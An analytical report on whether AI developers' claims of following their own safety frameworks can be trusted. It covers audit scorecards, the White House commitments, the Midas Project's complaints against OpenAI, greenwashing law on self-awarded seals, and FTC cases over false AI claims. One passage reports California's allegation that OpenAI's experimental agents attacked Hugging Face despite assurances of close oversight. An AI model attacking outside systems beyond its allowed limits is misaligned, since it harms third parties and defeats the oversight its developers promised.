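Internal audit was among the lowest-scoring subjects. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, with only 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed procedures.

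Marks for external audit varied much more. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance, and Anthropic scored 75%. OpenAI scored 50%, mainly for outside checks of its security and safeguards, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic's policy now lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish anything that is not confidential.

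The scoring criteria are deliberately ambitious, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. The main limitation is that the evaluators scored only the text, so a company would get no credit for excellent internal audits it never mentions and can score well for a firm promise it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share its test results.

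No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. A developer can therefore announce that its safeguards were "sufficient under our framework" while outsiders have no figure to compare the test results against.

### Scoring what companies say they did

Companies also claim to keep promises they made to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their risks. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored all 16 companies.

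The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in material that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", which could mean many things.

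The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). Apple had signed only about five months before the study period ended, while the others had signed more than a year before.

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, whether it had broken its promise or said nothing. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some companies published useful information anyway.

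The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other results. The commitment has three questions, so the 16 companies could earn at most 48 points. Only five companies scored above zero, and none got more than two points, so the average cannot be higher than 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half of the companies received full marks because they did not make models that produce either. If one of these companies advertised its overall score as proof that it had kept its promises, it would be counting points for promises that did not apply to it.

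### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework requires it to put safeguards in place before releasing a model with a "high" risk rating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote in the accompanying report that this was the first launch it was treating as high in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, so it could have chosen a lower rating.

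Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's AI safety law, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

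OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the rule. The two sides' readings were:

- Midas Project: a model needs the extra safeguards if it has high cybersecurity risk.
- OpenAI: a model needs them if it has high cybersecurity risk *and* can work autonomously over long periods.

OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The clarification therefore arrived together with the model whose release depended on it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but no such rule applies to a voluntary framework, so the company that wrote it can choose the reading that suits it. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, but it could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release.

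In August, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused "some internal work" on Astra until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). The version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a commitment to "halt further development" at critical thresholds. Whether the partial pause met that commitment depends on the commitment's exact conditions and on what work continued. Outsiders know little about the work that continued.

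The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its latest models, including for the danger of losing control of them, but had not done so. This complaint should be easier to settle than the February one because anyone can check whether a company has published a document, although the two sides could still disagree about what counts as a risk assessment.

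Neither complaint appears to have led to a public ruling. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a different matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, after the company had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI said that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A company can therefore face legal action over its general assurances about safety, even if nobody proves that it broke its framework.

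### What a claim to follow one's own framework tells a reader

When an AI developer says it follows its own safety framework, readers can infer that it has written rules and that somebody with authority there believes it is keeping them. This is useful because employees, journalists and regulators can quote the rules back at the company. But readers cannot infer whether the rules are strict enough, whether last year's version was stricter, or who checked that the company follows them. They also cannot use the claim to compare developers, since each developer is referring to a different document.

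How much the claim rules out depends on how the company worded its promises:

| Promise | Could an outsider notice a breach? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Anthropic will get an outside review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models | Only partly, because Anthropic decides which models and reports qualify |
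| xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | No, because xAI would not break this promise by leaving the system running |

Commitments with deadlines are the easiest to check, and companies sometimes report missing them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also disclosed a few other lapses and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that, to avoid rushed work, it was extending the interval to six months, which the late tests would have met with almost three months to spare.

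## What greenwashing enforcement says about self-awarded seals

Greenwashing means making a product seem better for the environment than it is. Makers of paint, mattresses and cleaning products were awarding themselves green seals long before AI developers published safety frameworks, so regulators and courts have already considered when such seals mislead people. Buyers of green products, like buyers of AI systems, have trouble checking sellers' claims themselves. The FTC, which brought the case against TRUSTe, has pointed out that shoppers can't confirm that a product contains recycled material if it looks and performs like new material. A seal can solve this problem if somebody has checked the claim.

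### The American rule on seals

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, tell companies how to avoid deceiving people with environmental claims. They do not have the force of law (Mondaq, 2015). But if a company's claim is inconsistent with them, the FTC can bring a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceiving customers or treating them unfairly.

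Section 260.6 of the Guides, which the online federal code reproduces as eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, covers five points:

1. It is deceptive to misrepresent, even by implication, that an independent third party has certified or endorsed a product.
2. Using a certifier's name or logo may count as an endorsement. The company should then follow the FTC's separate guides on endorsements, including the one on disclosing ties to the endorser.
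3. A company needs evidence for every claim that a seal reasonably conveys, even if a third party awarded it.
4. A seal that does not convey what it is based on probably implies a general environmental benefit. Companies can hardly ever prove such a benefit, so they should not use these seals.
5. A company can prevent the deception with clear and prominent wording that limits the seal to specific benefits.

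The first worked example is a paint advertisement with a "GreenLogo" seal and the words "GreenLogo for Environmental Excellence". The FTC expects readers to conclude that an independent, expert certifier awarded the seal and that the paint has far-reaching environmental benefits. If the manufacturer awarded the seal itself and no independent certifier evaluated the paint, the advertisement is deceptive.

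The manufacturer may keep the seal if it makes clear that it awards the seal itself and says what the seal is for. If the figure is accurate, "We award GreenLogo to our own paints that contain at least 30% recycled material" should do both. "GreenLogo: made with 30% recycled material" would still suggest an outside certifier, and "We award GreenLogo to our own paints" would still leave readers thinking that the paint was excellent for the environment in general.

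Several of the other examples concern organisations that are neither the seller nor fully independent of it:

| Seal | Who is behind it | FTC's view |
|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Degradable Materials | A trade association, but a consensus body maintains the standards and an independent auditor applies them | Probably not deceptive |
| The Forest Products Industry Association | A competent industry certifier, as its name makes clear | Probably not deceptive |
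| "Certified Non-Toxic" | A certifier with a non-industry majority on its board, but industry members can veto changes to the standards | Deceptive |
| EcoFriendly Building Association | An association that the seller belongs to, which has not evaluated the product | Deceptive without an explanation |
| No Chlorine Products Association | An outside nonprofit to which the seller paid a reasonable fee | Not deceptive |

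The "Certified Non-Toxic" example is the strictest. The certifier uses standards from a consensus body and outsiders hold most of its board seats, but its seal is still deceptive because industry members can veto changes to the standards. The same reasoning would count against a consortium that advertised its AI safety seal as independent while its member developers could block stricter rules.

The FTC is less strict about disclosing certification fees, because it thinks consumers expect companies to pay for certification. That is reasonable as a disclosure rule, but it doesn't settle whether the certifier was strict. The third point partly covers this, since a seller can't rely on a seal whose criteria are too weak to support the claims it conveys.

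### A certificate for anyone who paid

Tested Green sold environmental certifications from Washington, DC, between February 2009 and April 2010. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC, Complaint* (2011), a "Rapid" certification cost $189.95 a year and a "Pro" one $549.95. On its website, Tested Green told applicants they would answer questions about their green activities. Pro applicants also had to supply documents and might receive a site visit.

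The FTC alleged that none of this was a condition of certification. Applicants only had to give their name and address and pay by credit card, and Tested Green certified all 129 who did so. If each bought one year at the list price, the company earned between about $24,500 and $70,900. It repeatedly emailed about 30,000 people, claiming more than 45,000 certifications and later more than 65,000.

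Tested Green also advertised endorsements from the National Green Business Association and the National Association of Government Contractors. Tested Green's owner, Jeremy Claeys, owned and operated both of these businesses, so their endorsements gave customers no independent support for the seal.

For AI certification, the most useful part of the case is the FTC's charge that Tested Green provided the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. It gave customers a logo for their websites and a "verification" page they could edit themselves. The customers displayed the seal to the public, but the FTC held Tested Green responsible for equipping them to do so. Some customers may have believed they had earned the seal, although a business that became "Pro" certified without submitting any documents had reason to doubt it.

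The remedy was mild and required no payment. The FTC's *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC, Decision and Order* (2011) prohibits Claeys and his company from misrepresenting whether anyone has evaluated a product, what expertise the evaluators have, how many certifications they have issued or whether an endorser is independent. They must also disclose their ties to endorsers. The order runs until at least February 2031.

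### Greenlist, a serious system with an unclear label

SC Johnson, which makes household products, is a closer parallel to an AI developer with its own safety framework. In 2001 it created Greenlist, an internal system that rates ingredients by their effects on health and the environment. The company's scientists use the ratings to choose ingredients for new products and improve old ones. Greenlist received a Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge Award in 2006.

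In January 2008 the company began putting a Greenlist label on Windex, a glass cleaner. The front showed two leaves above the words "Greenlist Ingredients". On the back of the label, which buyers had to read through the back of the bottle, the company described Greenlist as a rating system for promoting "environmentally responsible ingredients" and gave its own web address. Its competitor Clorox had just announced a line of cleaning products with a seal from the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Shoppers might therefore have seen a company's own mark and an outside group's seal on the same shelf.

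Wayne Koh, a Windex buyer, sued SC Johnson, alleging that the Greenlist label looked like a third party's seal of approval and let the company charge as much as 50% more than competitors. He said he would not have paid the higher price if he had known that SC Johnson had created Greenlist itself. The company replied that the label mentioned no third party, called Greenlist a "rating system" and referred readers to the company's own website.

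In *Koh v. SC Johnson & Son, Inc* (2010), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the suit. He accepted that these details might weaken Koh's case but found it plausible that a reasonable consumer would think the label came from a third party. No court ever ruled that the label was deceptive. In July 2011 SC Johnson (2011) announced that it had settled this suit and a similar one in Wisconsin for an undisclosed sum and would stop using the logo in its current form on Windex. Its chief executive, Fisk Johnson, said that "in retrospect we could have been more transparent about what the logo signified". The company maintained that the label had met all applicable rules and that it had never meant to mislead anyone.

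Greenlist is an example of an overclaim without obvious dishonesty. SC Johnson had written rules, applied them and, by its own account, put the logo only on its highest-rated products. But shoppers could not tell from the front of the bottle who had written the rules. An AI developer could have the same problem with a badge for its own framework, however carefully it follows the framework. Trellis' *SC Johnson Settles Lawsuits Over Greenlist Logo* reports that Johnson afterwards wanted to explain to consumers how and why the company rates chemicals, which would have helped them more than the logo did.

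### The FTC's cases against companies' own seals

In 2013 the FTC also took action directly against a manufacturer, Ecobaby Organics, which displayed the seal of the National Association of Organic Mattress Industry on its promotional material. According to the FTC, Ecobaby ran this association and used it to award the seal to its own mattresses without applying objective standards. The FTC alleged that another mattress company, Moonlight Slumber, gave its mattresses a "Green Safety Shield" without disclosing that the shield was its own designation.

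In 2017, the FTC charged two paint companies with failing to disclose that they had awarded their environmental seals to themselves. Benjamin Moore used a "Green Promise" seal, and ICP Construction used one called "Eco Assurance" for its Muralo paints. In guidance for businesses, the FTC criticized advertisers that hide where their seals come from.

The FTC (2018) announced that the final orders require both paint companies to disclose that the seals are their own. The FTC's *In the Matter of Benjamin Moore & Co., Inc* requires the company to disclose any unexpected tie to an endorser very near the claim, where people can see both at once, and a hyperlink or pop-up does not count. Many AI companies' trust pages would fail this test, because visitors have to click on a badge to find out what it means. Benjamin Moore neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it may have to pay civil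 penalties if it breaks the order.

### The warning letters of 2015

In September 2015 FTC staff wrote to five organisations that provided environmental seals and to businesses that displayed them. The FTC counted 28 businesses in its press release but 32 in a blog post about the same letters. It did not publish their names.

The staff were worried about seals that did not explain their basis. The FTC's one-page *Green Certification Examples* shows two versions of a "Green Approved" seal from an imaginary institute. The bad version has no other text. The good one adds "Biodegradable", "Recyclable" and "Compostable", and the FTC does not consider it deceptive if those claims are accurate.

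The letters went to both groups because certifiers and advertisers each have duties under Section 5. The staff told certifiers that their websites included advice on using the logo but apparently no instruction to add qualifying language. It would be fair to ask AI certifiers whether they tell businesses to add such language.

In the letters, the FTC asked recipients what they were doing to comply. It had not determined that anyone had broken the law, and it took no enforcement action at the time. Because the recipients' names are secret, outsiders can't check whether the seals improved. The letters are good evidence of what FTC staff considered risky, but they do little to show that warnings work.

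Customers can also use the Guides in their own lawsuits. *Court Approves $1.5 Million Settlement in Greenwashing Case* (Mon and Rogers, 2025) describes a class action over cleaning products that Rust-Oleum had labelled "non-toxic" and "Earth Friendly". The plaintiffs relied on the FTC's interpretation of "non-toxic", while Rust-Oleum argued that the Guides were not "valid metrics". The $1.5 million settlement left that dispute without a final decision, but it cost Rust-Oleum more than a warning letter would have.

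### How common doubtful green claims are in Europe

In a 2020 study for the European Commission, researchers assessed 150 environmental claims about various products for clarity, accuracy and verifiability. They judged 53% to be vague, misleading or unfounded. The Commission also reported that 40% of claims had no supporting evidence, and that about half of the roughly 230 environmental labels in the EU had weak verification or none.

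These figures are useful but rough. Even if the 150 claims were a random sample, the margin of error for the 53% would be about eight percentage points. "Vague" and "unfounded" are also very different faults, since a vague claim may describe a good product.

National consumer authorities and the Commission published a second set of figures in January 2021, after searching companies' websites. They examined 344 claims that had looked dubious at first sight and had reason to believe that 42% were false or deceptive. In 59% of cases, the company had not provided easily accessible evidence for its claim. The authorities chose claims that looked suspicious, so the 42% does not apply to green claims in general. It does suggest that many claims that look doubtful to an expert may be acceptable.

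### Practices that the EU bans outright

European consumer law normally requires a case-by-case judgement of whether a practice would mislead people. But the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) also has a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Its first four entries concern borrowed authority. A trader, which is the law's term for a business selling to consumers, must not:

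- claim to have signed a code of conduct when it has not
- display a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation
- claim that a public or other body has endorsed a code of conduct when it has not
- claim that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised the trader or its product when this is untrue, or make such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval

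The last entry is the broadest. It would cover an app developer that told consumers a standards body had approved its chatbot when the developer had only sent the body a draft. It would also cover a company that had a real approval but ignored its conditions.

A self-made seal can fall outside this list because a company needs no one else's authorisation to use a mark it designed. The seal may still be misleading, but an authority then has to prove this in each case.

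The directive's provisions on codes of conduct could also matter for safety frameworks. They define a code as a set of rules, not imposed by law, for traders who undertake to be bound by it, and a single trader can be the "code owner". Under Article 6, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code it has advertised that it is bound by, if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. Whether a developer's own framework qualifies as a code is open to argument. If it does, a company that promises an annual outside audit takes a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider an audit" instead.

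### The new conditions for sustainability labels

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has allowed traders to display a "sustainability label" to consumers only if a public authority established the label or it is based on a qualifying certification scheme. The term covers voluntary marks that promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics.

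A qualifying scheme must use third-party verification and publish its terms, including the requirements that products or companies have to meet. It must also satisfy four further conditions:

1. *Open access.* Any trader that is willing and able to meet the requirements can join on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. A label that a company reserves for its own products fails here.
2. *Consultation.* The scheme's owner develops the requirements in consultation with relevant experts and stakeholders. It has to ask them but does not need their agreement.
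3. *Consequences.* The scheme has procedures for dealing with non-compliance, and these provide for suspending or withdrawing the label.
4. *Independent monitoring.* A third party checks compliance by an objective procedure. Its competence and independence, from both the trader and the scheme's owner, must be based on international, EU or national standards and procedures, such as ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products.

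These conditions are much easier to meet than those for a consensus standard. One company can own a scheme and decide what goes into it, as long as it consults others, lets competitors join and leaves the checking to someone else. That seems a sensible compromise, because private schemes can move quickly without the conflict of interest that matters most to buyers.

AIUC-1, the private certification for AI agents, would probably meet the directive's condition on consultation, since security chiefs and academics comment on its requirements. To meet the condition on consequences, it would need to publish what happens after a failed quarterly test. Independent monitoring would be the hardest condition to meet, because AIUC has so many roles in its own scheme. The directive does not require AIUC-1 to meet these conditions, because it is not a sustainability label, but they are a convenient checklist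 for buyers.

The directive also bans traders from making an environmental claim about an entire product or business when the claim concerns only one aspect of it. For instance, a trader may not say "made with recycled material" if this gives the impression that the whole product is recycled when only the packaging is. AI announcements commonly make the same mistake, as when a company says "our model is certified" but its certificate covers only its management system.

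Promises about the future also need more support. A company that advertises that it will be climate neutral by 2035 must have public, verifiable commitments and a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check its progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Few AI developers' promises about safeguards for future models would pass a similar test, because most of their frameworks set few measurable targets.

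### Early enforcement and the abandoned companion law

According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the new rules also cover products that were already on the market, so companies could not sell off everything with an old label. This worried manufacturers with large unsold stocks. On 30 June 2026 the EU's consumer authorities agreed on common, non-binding principles for such "old stock", according to the cosmetics trade association CTPA (2026). The principles are meant to encourage a pragmatic approach. By early December the bans had been in force for only about ten weeks, so it is too soon to judge their effect.

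The Green Claims Directive, proposed in March 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to get an independent verifier's approval before making most explicit environmental claims. In June 2025, amid complaints about the burden on very small businesses, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. In April 2026, C2C Certified (2026), which runs a product certification scheme, described the proposal as "now withdrawn".

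The EU has kept the rules on labels but not the general duty to have claims checked in advance. A company can still write "30% less plastic" without a verifier, but it must be able to defend the figure. Checking every claim first would catch more errors, but a small firm might have to pay for a verifier each time it changed its packaging. The cost and delay would be greater for AI companies that update their models every few weeks.

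### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Safety is at least as hard for a buyer to check as recycled content. A customer who tries a chatbot for an afternoon will learn whether it is helpful, but not whether it resists a determined attacker or what its developer does after a failed test. "Safe" is also as broad a word as "green", and people who see a shield icon with no explanation may assume that someone has checked everything they care about.

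The comparison works best for questions about who awarded a seal. The FTC could object to Tested Green once it knew that nobody had evaluated the customers and that Claeys owned the associations endorsing him. It did not need to measure anyone's environmental performance. An authority could investigate a self-awarded AI safety badge in the same way, without first deciding what makes a model safe.

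The FTC's approach to claims about the quality itself is harder to transfer to AI safety documents. In the paint cases, the FTC could write the test into its orders. "Zero" meant no emissions in micrograms per cubic metre and no volatile organic compounds (the chemicals that evaporate from paint) in grams per litre, with an exception for harmless traces. Even so, the FTC replaced its five-year-old policy on such claims in 2018, partly because emission testing had become cheap.

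AI safety has no unit comparable to the one for a paint's emissions, which do not depend on how hard someone tries to find them. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in one out of 1,000 attempts to misuse it. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even though "99.9% safe" sounds excellent. Cleverer attempts will also raise the failure rate itself.

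The European Union's directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, but many AI buyers are businesses. It does not protect a bank that buys a chatbot model for its call centre, for example. According to the European Commission, the 2024 amendments did not change this scope. National law may fill part of the gap. Bird & Bird's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive* notes that Germany, Italy and Denmark have used existing laws against greenwashing between businesses. The distinction matters less in the United States because the Green Guides also apply to business buyers, and one of their examples is a sales brochure for the lighting industry.

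Some labels on consumer AI products might fall under the new EU rules. The European Union interprets "social characteristics" broadly, with examples that include respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments. An "ethical AI" seal on a consumer app could therefore arguably be a sustainability label, and would then need a qualifying scheme. A seal that promised only protection against hackers probably would not count as a sustainability label.

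Finally, much AI safety material is not advertising. EU consumer law covers statements directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A framework that a developer writes for legislators may fall outside it, and so may a "standard" from a campaign group that sells nothing. But if the developer's marketing team puts "built to our safety standard" next to a subscription price, that statement becomes part of a commercial practice, even if the framework itself hasn't changed, and the company may have to defend it under that law.

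## Enforcement against false claims of compliance and testing

American authorities have pursued sellers of AI products under general laws against deception. All the completed cases below ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases still show which claims regulators consider worth pursuing and what a settlement may require a company to do.

### The American test for deception

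The main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which is also the legal basis for the Green Guides. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled.

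The FTC judges an advertisement by what its intended audience knows, so an advertisement aimed at doctors is judged by what doctors know. "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" might therefore be acceptable in a bid that security specialists will read but misleading in an app store. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A developer that advertises certification to "the X safety standard" could therefore be liable even if it meant only its own standard. An explanation further down the page may not help, because reasonable people often read only the headline.

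Materiality is rarely an obstacle in safety cases, since the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to buyers.

Under a 1984 policy, the FTC also expects a company to have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. The amount of evidence needed depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of research and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Favourable results obtained after publication do not undo the violation, although the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true.

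### accessiBe and the accessibility guidelines

accessiBe made claims about a document that it had not written. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from the World Wide Web Consortium and explain how to make websites usable for people with disabilities. Since 2019 accessiBe has sold accessWidget, a plug-in that it advertised as making any website comply with them. The most popular plan cost $490 a year.

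According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of the requirements immediately and that its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. It also claimed that the software would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. In a Facebook post, the company promised automatic compliance "at the AA level", the middle of three levels and the one accessibility rules usually adopt.

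Percentages are a poor way to describe compliance with WCAG, because a site must satisfy every applicable criterion at its chosen level and those below it. Version 2.1 has 50 criteria up to level AA. If a tool had a 99% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 50 only about 61% of the time. A claim covering "any website" was therefore very ambitious, even for good software.

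The FTC alleged that many sites failed on basic elements. On one, a blind visitor's screen reader would have described a picture of meat as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". On others, a screen reader read a five-star rating as a "previous" button, or keyboard users could not leave a search box. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand. This is the most damaging allegation because it means the company had evidence against its claim while making it.

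The advertisements also left out that the product did not fix PDF files, audio or video unless customers bought additional services. If accessiBe mentioned this at all, it did so in places like its terms of service.

accessiBe also arranged apparently independent praise. It paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review and approved the text before publication. The site disclosed the partnership only after readers complained, in small print at the end. In some cases, according to the FTC, accessiBe or people working for it asked reviewers to leave out the word "sponsored".

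accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in April 2025. The company had to pay $1 million and may not claim that its automated products make or keep any website compliant unless it has evidence. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines this evidence as tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. accessiBe must also disclose its ties to reviewers and tell customers before they pay that the product does not fix pages on other companies' domains.

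accessiBe claimed on its home page that 167,743 businesses trusted it. If all of them were customers, the $1 million payment came to only about $6 each. The evidence requirement is probably a greater burden, because accessibility experts, including the World Wide Web Consortium, say automated testing alone cannot establish whether a site complies. accessiBe would need people to check sites, the expense its customers were hoping to avoid.

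Many customers bought these products to avoid lawsuits. LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025), by a disability rights lawyer, cites a count of more than a thousand companies sued over accessibility in 2024 despite having a widget on their sites. The count, which covers all vendors, shows that buying a product advertised as compliant did not guarantee that a customer would avoid a lawsuit. It does not show that widgets make lawsuits more likely.

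### Evolv and its testers

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that check people for weapons as they walk through. By late 2024 more than 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false.

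A second charge concerned the independence of the scanners' testing. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), an American research centre, as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

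NCS4 gave Evolv 2.84 points out of 3 in the public version of its results, but a private version gave the detection of large knives only 1.3, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walkthroughs (42%). With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but even 25% would mean that the scanner does not detect all weapons.

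The BBC also saw a draft in which an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the words "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 replied that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. Letting a manufacturer correct factual errors is normal, so feedback alone doesn't mean a test wasn't independent. Evolv defended keeping some results private, saying that publishing them would show attackers how to get past the scanners. That is a good reason to withhold the type of knife, but it doesn't justify advertising the higher score without a warning.

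In a February 2024 press release, Evolv listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the bodies that had found its scanners "highly effective". The BBC discovered that the NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv then said an independent company had "tested and validated" the system using NPSA standards. The company, Metrix NDT, confirmed that it had tested the system but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was outside its remit.

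Evolv settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have evidence for any future claim about detection or testing. Certain schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. Schools that cancelled did not get back what they had already paid. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot obtain money under the provision it used here, and he thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

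Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*, a news report on the settlement. But the FTC had alleged that Evolv's weapons scanners did not reliably detect weapons.

### Accuracy figures from the wrong tests

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it said had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for either claim. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. The final order, from January 2025, required no payment, but it requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or about performance across genders,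 ethnicities and skin tones.

The word "bias" was a difficulty because people disagree about what counts as biased software. Ferguson argued in a separate statement that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must be able to support every reasonable reading. By the same argument, a developer that calls its model "safe" without defining the word would need evidence about other dangers too if it has only tested whether the model refuses to help with weapons.

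Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing, although Workado said it also covered blog posts and Wikipedia entries. An independent test on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The order, which became final in August 2025, imposes no payment but requires Workado to have evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

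A figure like 98% may be right for the texts in one test but badly wrong for the texts customers submit. Safety scores have the same weakness. If a developer tests a model's refusals only in English, the result is weak evidence of how the model responds in Swahili.

State authorities can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 (a hallucination is something the AI makes up). In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with the company, having concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and did not have to pay any money. If it advertises such figures in future, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

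Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. If the company disclosed its method, a hospital could see whether anyone had checked that many, and how the company had defined "severe".

### Statements to investors and to government buyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has also acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. One of them, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" on its website and social media. The SEC found this claim false, and the firm paid $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

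The Global Predictions case is closer to an overclaim about status than any of the FTC's AI cases. The company was registered with the SEC, as were thousands of other advisers. Registration does not mean that the SEC has examined an adviser's software, but the phrase "regulated AI" suggests that someone has.

A false self-assessment can cost a company far more if the customer is the US government. The False Claims Act makes a company liable for up to three times the government's losses, plus penalties, if it knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

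MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to score its own cybersecurity against 110 government requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the real score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for these facts. A whistleblower received $851,000.

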